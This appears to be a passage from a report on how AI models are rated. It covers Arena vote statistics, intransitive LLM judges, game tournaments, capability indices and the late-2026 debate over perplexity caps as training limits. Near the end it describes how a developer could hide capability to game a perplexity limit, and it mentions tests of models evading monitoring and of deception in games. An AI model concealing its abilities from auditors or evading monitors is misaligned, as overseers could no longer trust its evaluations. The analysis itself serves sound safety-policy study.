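*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to test a more specific idea, that the better of two versions of one language model wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. The economist Gérard Debreu argued in 1960 that this happens with two recordings of the same piece of music, because people compare them on the few details that differ. Choosing between either recording and a different kind of music is more a matter of taste.

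To test this, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of i against j = k × (rating of i − rating of j)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related pair, after dropping ties:

| Relation | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes | A predicted 70% becomes (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 | 76% |
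| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 | 74% |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 | 72% |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of 60.3%. The multiplier for versions is the least certain of the three because it is based on 17 pairs in the older data and falls to about 1.2 if the fit includes ties. Related models also tie more often than unrelated ones, in about 44% of votes compared with 35%.

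Because k is always positive, the higher-rated model remains the favourite in every matchup, so the multipliers break additivity without creating a cycle of favourites. Suppose two versions of one model have ratings of 1 and 0.5 in log-odds units, and an unrelated model has a rating of 0. If k is 1.37 for the matchup between the two versions, the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.685 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.185, so the cyclic part is about 0.06 per matchup. That is not far below the typical 0.09 in Xing's data, so some of what Xing measured could come from model families.

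The result also fits poorly with Xing's explanation. Votes between near-copies are more decisive than the models' ratings imply. If limited attention were the main cause, they should be less decisive, because near-copies are hard to tell apart.

Bakshi and colleagues then tested whether rating models with more parameters could predict held-out votes better. They measured loss in nats, like the logistic losses in earlier sections (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). Their baseline, a Bradley–Terry model that also predicts ties, had a loss of about 1.05 nats per vote. More flexible models, including a relative of the blade-chest model that can represent cycles, reduced this loss by at most 0.0002 nats. On pairs of language models missing from the training data, the flexible models did worse than the baseline.

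A correction with six extra parameters, based on which models are related, gained about 0.001 nats on both tests. Nearly all of the gain on held-out votes came from better predictions of ties. There may be little for a cyclic model to learn, since Xing's estimate is similarly small at 0.0013 bits (about 0.0009 nats).

The correction barely changed the leaderboard, and no model moved by more than 8 Elo points. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between two versions were enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 percentage points. Using votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

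### Voters who disagree

Moondra and colleagues argue that a single leaderboard also hides differences in what groups of voters want. They analysed 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. About 72% of these votes cancel out, with each vote for one model over another matched by a vote the other way.

That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because closely matched models would produce it even if all voters had the same tastes. If the favourite wins 64% of the votes in a matchup, the other 36% cancel an equal number of the favourite's votes, so 72% of all votes cancel out.

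When Moondra and colleagues fitted separate ratings for each language or language family, the gap between the best and worst models became much wider, in some cases by about a hundredfold. The rankings also changed. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

Small samples probably explain much of this. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, while a Bradley–Terry fit for 52 models has 51 free parameters and can match 50 votes almost perfectly, even if they are random. For Italian creative writing, the data included votes for Llama 4 Maverick over GPT-4.1 mini and for o3 over Amazon's Nova, but no votes directly linking the two pairs, yet the fit still ranked all four. Moondra and colleagues also tested each group's ratings on the same votes they had used to fit them. Random groups of votes gave smaller gaps than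 language groups did, which suggests that language has some real effect, but a test on held-out votes would be much more convincing.

They also propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set predicts its winner with enough confidence. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. Coverage is a weak standard, because a confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, even if people voted at random.

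Even if voters in different languages disagree, their pooled votes need not form a cycle. If half prefer A to B and half prefer B to A, the result is a tie. A cycle requires a more specific pattern of disagreement, like that of the three judges who ranked accuracy, caution and brevity differently.

### AI judges

Developers often replace human voters with a language model, which is faster and cheaper. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, ranks models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers over those of one fixed baseline model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of baseline affects the ranking. The researchers used answers from 20 models, showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders, and averaged the results.

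They first looked for intransitive judgments on individual instructions, using four sets of three models:

| Models compared | Intransitive, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Intransitive, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

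A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the answers made no difference, so position bias is not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more intransitive judgments.

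When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no three of the 20 models formed such a cycle. The rankings still depended on which model served as the baseline. Only 20% of models kept the same place under every baseline, and any two rankings agreed on an average of 61% of places.

A ranking can change with the baseline even without a cycle, because results against one baseline give a consistent order only if strong transitivity holds. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied head to head, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. Chance could also explain some of the swaps between closely matched models.

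Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. Compared with using a fixed baseline, this raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. With 20 models, the Kendall figures mean that the round robin ordered 13 of the 190 pairs differently from Arena, and the fixed baseline 17. Correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers helped much more. Without that correction, the round robin ordered 30 pairs differently, and the fixed baseline 35.

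The round robin removes the dependence on a baseline, but the result is still a single rating that depends on the pool. It also requires many matchups, so Xu and colleagues propose a shorter tournament that repeatedly matches a new model with opponents near its estimated level. For a leaderboard of 20, this takes five matchups instead of 20 and gives nearly the same ranking. However, the new model might never face a weaker model that has an unusual advantage over it.

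Recent tests of other judges found almost no cycles. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 3, compare school texts and student essays. None produced a strict cycle on either set of texts. In 4% to 29% of groups of three texts, however, they judged A tied with B and B tied with C but had a clear preference between A and C. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

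*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLM judges on summaries of 200 news articles, using two prompt layouts. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts. But among sets of three summaries where the judge gave the same verdicts in both orders, at most 1.7% were cycles, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had no cycles.

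Other papers describe the problem as much more widespread. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls cycles among AI judgments "pervasive", and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that intransitivity is common and worse for weaker judges. The findings differ partly because researchers count cycles differently. Brocai and Becker treat a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and Zarei and colleagues leave such verdicts out, sometimes keeping as few as 117 of 800 sets of three. Both choices remove the close comparisons where cycles are most likely. Xu and colleagues average the two orders, so even a judge with almost no preference usually ends up with a winner.

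Brocai and Becker also found that intransitivity was a poor predictor of a judge's quality. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts when the order of the two texts was swapped. Its ranking still matched the teachers' ranking about as well as GPT-5.4 nano's did, though GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78% of pairs. Gemma's reversals were mostly on texts close in quality, which have little effect on a ranking. Consistency on texts far apart in quality predicted accuracy much better.

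AI judges can disagree with one another, as human voters do. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged one another's answers. After adjusting for answer quality, each family favoured its own models by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The panel's make-up changed the winner in 18.5% of matchups, compared with a panel that balanced the families. A leaderboard based on AI judges therefore depends partly on which models do the judging.

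### Preference models with a cyclic term

The preference models that developers use to train chatbots usually give each answer one score, which rules out cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic term:

log-odds of answer i over answer j = score of i − score of j + cyclic term for i and j

This has the same form as multidimensional Elo, but a language model calculates each answer's score and vector from its text, so it can make predictions about answers that nobody has compared. Huang and colleagues keep the score separate because an earlier model with only cyclic terms can have trouble representing a cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it.

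They tested this case with artificial preferences in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. Both kinds of model first reached about 75% accuracy, the level expected from predicting the fourth answer's three wins and guessing the other three results. The models then learned the cycle, except for the smallest one without a separate score. The version with a separate score learned faster and ended up more accurate.

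On real data the gains were modest. RewardBench 2 tests whether a preference model can pick the best of four answers. With a small base model, Gemma 2B, the new method scored 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best model without a separate score. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for Bradley–Terry. Removing single components of the new method changed its average score by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so a gain of one point isn't much larger than the effect of ordinary design choices.

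These gains also aren't evidence that people's preferences contain cycles. Most of RewardBench 2 tests whether a good answer beats bad ones, which a single score can represent. The "cyclic" term is purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors average zero. Huang and colleagues found that theirs did not, so the term probably includes some ordinary differences in quality.

### Defects that voters don't see

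Language models may have weaknesses like KataGo's even though the cyclic part of Arena votes is small. Arena's votes average over prompts that visitors chose, and a model's opponent can't influence the prompt or the model's answer. An attacker can influence both by searching for prompts that make one particular model fail. Even a complete set of Arena votes with no cyclic part would be weak evidence of how well a model resists such attacks.

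Voters can also reward only what they notice, so an even split may hide an important difference, such as a subtle security flaw in working code. In Xing's model, if voters give a difference a tenth as much attention, it takes about 100 times as many votes to learn which answer is better, and if they give it none, no number of votes is enough.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an experiment where 25 people compared tilted bars, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good matches for a target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response times might therefore help identify close comparisons, but they aren't a reliable way to find hidden defects, since someone who never suspects a flaw may decide quickly.

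Rare defects would be hard to find even if voters always noticed them. Suppose a model wins half its votes but starts giving a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and loses each of those votes. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%. Detecting that change would take nearly 8 million votes by the earlier sample-size formula, more than four times the number in Bakshi and colleagues' main data set.

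## What score profiles show about frontier models

A score profile keeps a model's results for each task or skill separate, while pooled votes combine them. Profiles of current models are very uneven, and two models with almost the same overall rating can be hundreds of Elo points apart in a particular game. This unevenness alone doesn't show a cycle, because the models could still have a clear order from best to worst in every game.

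### Ratings and profiles from ten games

The Google DeepMind and Kaggle tournament gives each model an overall rating and a profile. By November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues had results from 147,015 matches played by 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In five of the ten games, both players see the whole board: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The other five involve hidden information, negotiation or teamwork: poker, Dark Hex, Bargaining, Word Association and the Coin Game.

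The overall rating comes from one Bradley–Terry fit to all ten games. Each match has a weight of 1 divided by the number of matches in its game, so all games count equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 Elo points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (356).

The profiles cover six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each game demands each skill, from 0 to 5, and skipped games they didn't know. On average they gave chess 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language, and Word Association 1.22 and 4.56. A model's score for a skill is then

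average over games of (the game's demand for the skill) × (the model's average predicted chance of winning − 0.5)

Plomecka and colleagues rescale the scores on each skill so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. A small difference on one skill can therefore look as large as a big difference on another.

The six skills also overlap. Across the ten games, the demand ratings for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.92, and those for uncertainty and social reasoning correlate at 0.92. So a profile can distinguish skill at board games from skill at bluffing and negotiation, but it can barely distinguish planning from tactics. Only three or four people rated Lines of Action, Dark Hex and the Coin Game, and they agreed poorly about the last two.

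Games with a wider span of ratings also have more influence on the profile. The fit used for the profile shrinks the ratings so strongly that they span 0.6 points in one game and 9.9 in another.

A profile built this way is still an average, and it can hide a serious weakness. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in six of the nine games it plays and second in two, but it ranks last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, 907 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The overall ratings imply a 60% chance that it beats Claude Fable 5.2, but the Dots and Boxes ratings imply less than 1%. The experts rated that game 4 out of 5 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, yet Gemini 4 Carbon's profile is at the upper end for all three because its other results outweigh this one.

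Plomecka and colleagues don't explain the result. The cause may be a technical limit rather than poor reasoning, since Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 46,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn in this game, more than twice as many as any other model. Either way, the problem is visible only in the game-by-game results.

### Two models with nearly the same rating

In the tournament's first release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an overall rating of 247 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. These ratings make a match between them almost exactly even. By November, they had played 378 matches against each other:

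| Game | Opus 5's rating minus Sol's | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | +333 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Lines of Action | +299 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Checkers | +284 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dots and Boxes | +143 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | −2 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | −10 | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | −42 | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | −65 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Chess | −442 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

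The ratings for each game imply that Opus 5 beats Sol 84% of the time at checkers and loses 93% of the time at chess. The direct results broadly agree with them, although several rest on only a few matches. Within each game, the results show no sign that either model has an advantage over the other beyond what the ratings predict, the kind of advantage found in a cycle like KataGo's.

The profiles only partly match this pair's results. Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol scores higher on the other three skills. But Sol easily wins at chess, the game the experts rated as demanding the most planning. Opus 5's advantage is in the other four board games rather than in planning generally.

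Some of the difference may come from how much reasoning each model does. Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it usually won, and Sol used about twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. However, Opus 5 also used three times as many in the Coin Game, where the two finished level.

By November, Sol's overall rating had fallen to 222 and Opus 5's was 248, although neither model had changed. Sixteen new models had joined in the meantime, and Plomecka and colleagues had rerun eight others with updated software. Opus 5 was also no longer playing Word Association. As in the earlier examples with copies, changes to the pool and the schedule can cause part of a rating gap.

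### How well one rating fits ten games

Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that, to compute an overall rating, they assume one number can summarise a model's strength across games. They don't test this assumption directly or look for cycles within any game. They report that the average gap between a model and an opponent is 235 Elo points in a single game but only 92 on the overall scale. Part of the difference is that some games leave more to chance. Ratings span 1,648 points in chess but only 317 in Bargaining, so one overall scale can't match the spread in both games.

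The overall rating depends on which matches take place. In one simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model from the pool and added it back with the same strength in every game. The top three models' ratings fell by 61 to 71 points because the simulated scheduler gave them fewer matches against much weaker opponents. These drops are about as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over second place.

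The ranking is more stable than the ratings. Six other ways of combining the games changed the order of at most 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and each kept at least four of the top five. Leaving out any one game kept the same four models at the top. These are good reasons to trust the ranking as a summary of average results, but all the methods average over games or opponents, so none could reveal a cycle.

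An earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models each played 40 games against every other model, might allow a better test. Forty games are about enough to detect a 73% win rate. Plomecka and colleagues used the full results only to check that their scheduler gives nearly the same ranking with fewer games. Since they compared two sets of single ratings, they could have missed a cycle.

The published ratings produce a cycle if each pair of models is compared by the number of games in which each leads. Of the nine games that all three models play, Sol is rated above Opus 5 in five, Opus 5 above Gemini 3.1 Pro in six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro above Sol in five. But like the cycles over tasks described earlier, this one comes from ignoring the size of each lead. It also depends on a 2-point lead in Dark Hex and a 4-point lead in the Coin Game, both well within the margin of error.

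### Social games and roles

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) found similar unevenness in 22 games about cooperation, bargaining, bluffing and secret roles. It tested ten models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, so the results are limited as direct evidence about frontier models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o lead the overall ratings, which cover the 18 competitive games. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, comes last overall but ranks first in three of the games.

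Ranking first in one game is weak evidence of skill, because each model played only 54 matches in most games and some games involve a lot of luck. The results for groups of games are more reliable. In the four bluffing games, Gemma3-4B ranks third and the much larger Gemma3-27B ranks last. He and colleagues checked how closely two halves of the data agreed, and found that the rankings for bluffing, economic and simple strategy games differ from the overall ranking by more than noise would explain.

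The overall ranking also depends heavily on games with secret roles, which supply 43% of the competitive matches. Giving all five groups of games equal weight produces nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. The average is therefore stable here too, even though it describes some groups poorly.

A rating for a single game can also hide differences. In Resistance, most players try to complete missions while a few secret spies sabotage them. GPT-5-mini has the highest rating of the ten models when playing against the spies (1296), but only a middling rating as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B is also middling as a spy (1050), but has the lowest rating against the spies (603). Testers who care about deception would need the spy rating on its own, because the game-level rating combines the ability to deceive with the ability to detect deception.

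Some weaknesses are easy to describe from the matches. In a bargaining game, for example, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens being divided. An opponent could exploit that without being a better player overall.

### Similar index scores, different results

The same problem arises outside games. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from 2025 scores 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. This 3-point gap is small, about two months of progress at the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it would matter to someone choosing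 a model for programming.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders held the models to the same standards as human staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were close on the index, tied for first at 65%.

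*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the successors to these models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the top two on the index in November. They had roughly the same index score, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

This gap is large, but the test had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied by about 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The result is therefore better evidence that models tied on an index can differ in practice than it is of the exact size of that difference.

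An index can also hide what models do when they don't know an answer. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on half of the other 400 and gives 200 wrong answers, while the second guesses on 4% of them and gives 16. An index based on accuracy would give both models the same score, but a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers would separate them.

### The case for one number

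Despite these differences, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and programming.

An index turns this pattern into a score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale:

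expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of one player. Each benchmark also has its own slope, because a small gain in capability raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. The fit needs only some of the scores for each model, so it can compare models scored on different benchmarks, including models released years apart.

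Principal component analysis measures how much of a table of scores one number can describe. It first puts all benchmarks on the same scale, then looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first component. The second component accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of r, the first component accounts for

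(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variation. With 12 unrelated benchmarks, that would be only 8%. In data from July 2026 on 96 model configurations, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, for which the formula gives 81%. The actual figure was 79%. Zhu counts the same model at two effort settings as two configurations.

One dimension also accounts for most of the variation in other tables of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for a different set of scores. Even for tests of creativity, *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% among 83 models.

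These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the pool. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both old and new models raises the correlations. Suppose each score on 12 benchmarks is a model's general level plus a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific parts have a standard deviation of 3 points. If general levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, the first component accounts for 92% of the variation. If general levels have a standard deviation of 3 points, it accounts for 54%. The specific strengths are equally large in both pools, but they account for more of the variation when the models' general levels are close, which is when people most need help choosing between them.

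Zhu's data show some of this effect. Zhu used factor analysis, a related method that separates what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation and closely followed models' release dates. Removing the effect of release date lowered its share to 59.6%, but the margin of error on that drop included zero.

Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews an early analysis of 29 models that found three dimensions: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Another early analysis found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts arise because the tests don't yet cover a broad enough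 range of abilities. If every benchmark in a table tests similar skills, one number will summarise the scores well even if the models differ in skills the benchmarks don't test.

### What remains after the first dimension

Parallel analysis, the usual check for further dimensions, compares each component with what random data of the same size would produce. By this standard, Zhu's data support only one dimension. But Zhu also tested whether further dimensions help with prediction, by predicting scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from scores on the other 11. An average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the missing score, and using three factors raised this to 81%.

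The gain was small and depended on the prediction method. It appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single average. Zhu's three factors also improved predictions of most of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to professional work.

For someone comparing two models, the error left by both predictions matters more. Predicting a model's missing benchmark score from the average of its other scores gave a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If two models have the same average and their errors are independent, their scores on the missing benchmark will typically differ by about 0.67 standard deviations, or 10 points if the benchmark's standard deviation is 15 points. Some of this difference is noise, but gaps like the one on Epoch AI's work tasks shouldn't be surprising even if one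 dimension describes most of the data.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked at the second dimension more closely, using models released up to late 2025. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and the second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on the second if they were good at operating computers and completing long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

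This was weak evidence on its own, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which could exaggerate differences between developers. But Lee's comparison shows a similar contrast in 2026, with OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first dimension. Models might have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers might work separately on many abilities because customers want all of them. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with existing benchmarks. The difference matters for safety because, if the second is right, an ability that developers neglect could lag while the index keeps rising.

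Results on safety benchmarks don't clearly follow the first dimension. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on benchmarks of how safely they act as agents. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, far below the 0.73 in Epoch AI's comparison, so the paper does not infer a general "safety" factor. The first component accounted for 49% of the variation. More capable models tended to be better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they read and less likely to flag harmless behaviour as dangerous.

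On AgentHarm, which tests whether models refuse harmful tasks, more capable models tended to refuse less often, but removing Meta's models slightly reversed this trend. The results therefore don't establish that more capable models refuse less often in general. They give even less reason to assume that more capable models refuse more.

He and colleagues found a similar gap for privacy. Models' overall game ratings correlated at 0.79 with a benchmark of general knowledge, but only at 0.17 and 0.28 with two benchmarks of whether models recognise when sharing private information is inappropriate. With ten models, a correlation of 0.28 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. How well models kept secrets in two of the games correlated at 0.76 and 0.65 with one of the privacy benchmarks, more closely than with general knowledge. Testing the relevant behaviour directly was therefore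 more informative than relying on how often a model won.

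## Using ratings and profiles in safety decisions

If a rating is used only to rank models, an error may lead someone to pick the second-best one. Errors are more serious when a number determines whether a developer may train or release a model. OpenAI's leaders proposed using a number this way in November 2026, and within two weeks Anthropic's chief science officer replied with data on how such a number could be misleading.

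### A limit on perplexity

The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, so the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Developers can measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

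OpenAI's chief scientist argues for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that current AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. If so, progress in prediction should track progress in AI generally.

OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The sample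 is small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the recent pace, or four and a half years at the earlier one. He says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (central paragraph of the proposal, quoted in David Manheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

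The strongest reason to use a general measure is that it can prompt caution before anyone knows which skill to test. But developers can't tell from it which safeguards to build. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They describe perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

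### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, developers can game it, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

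His main evidence compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

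The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points in capability. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. That is a serious problem for a safety limit, which is meant to keep capability from going too high.

A perplexity cap could still slow progress. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the capability of reasoning models with public weights rises 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier of those models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading developers, a cap would roughly halve their pace. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if a cap led developers to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

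Gaming the measure could be easy. Suppose a developer alters a model with a loss of 0.70 so that it always gives 10% of its probability to a meaningless token. Every real token now gets 0.9 times its old probability, so the loss rises by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to 0.805. This makes the model look eight months less advanced at the recent pace of progress, but the developer can restore its full capability by blocking the meaningless token whenever anyone uses the model.

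Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the similar example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. They think auditors would probably notice a trick that crude. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Even so, they consider a concrete metric harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

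Scores can also mislead when no one is gaming them. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, so only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also build a shared test set fairly easily.

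Larsen and colleagues worry more that developers could keep discovering better training methods under a cap without using them, and that progress could then jump once the cap was lifted, broken or evaded through a leak. They still favour a cap because it would provide more time and establish a standard that developers could extend.

Kaplan's figures are a good argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. *Perplexity and Intelligence* itself lists advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing developers among the proposal's problems. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score is also a single number, and outsiders would find it hard to check. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index relies on hundreds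 of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

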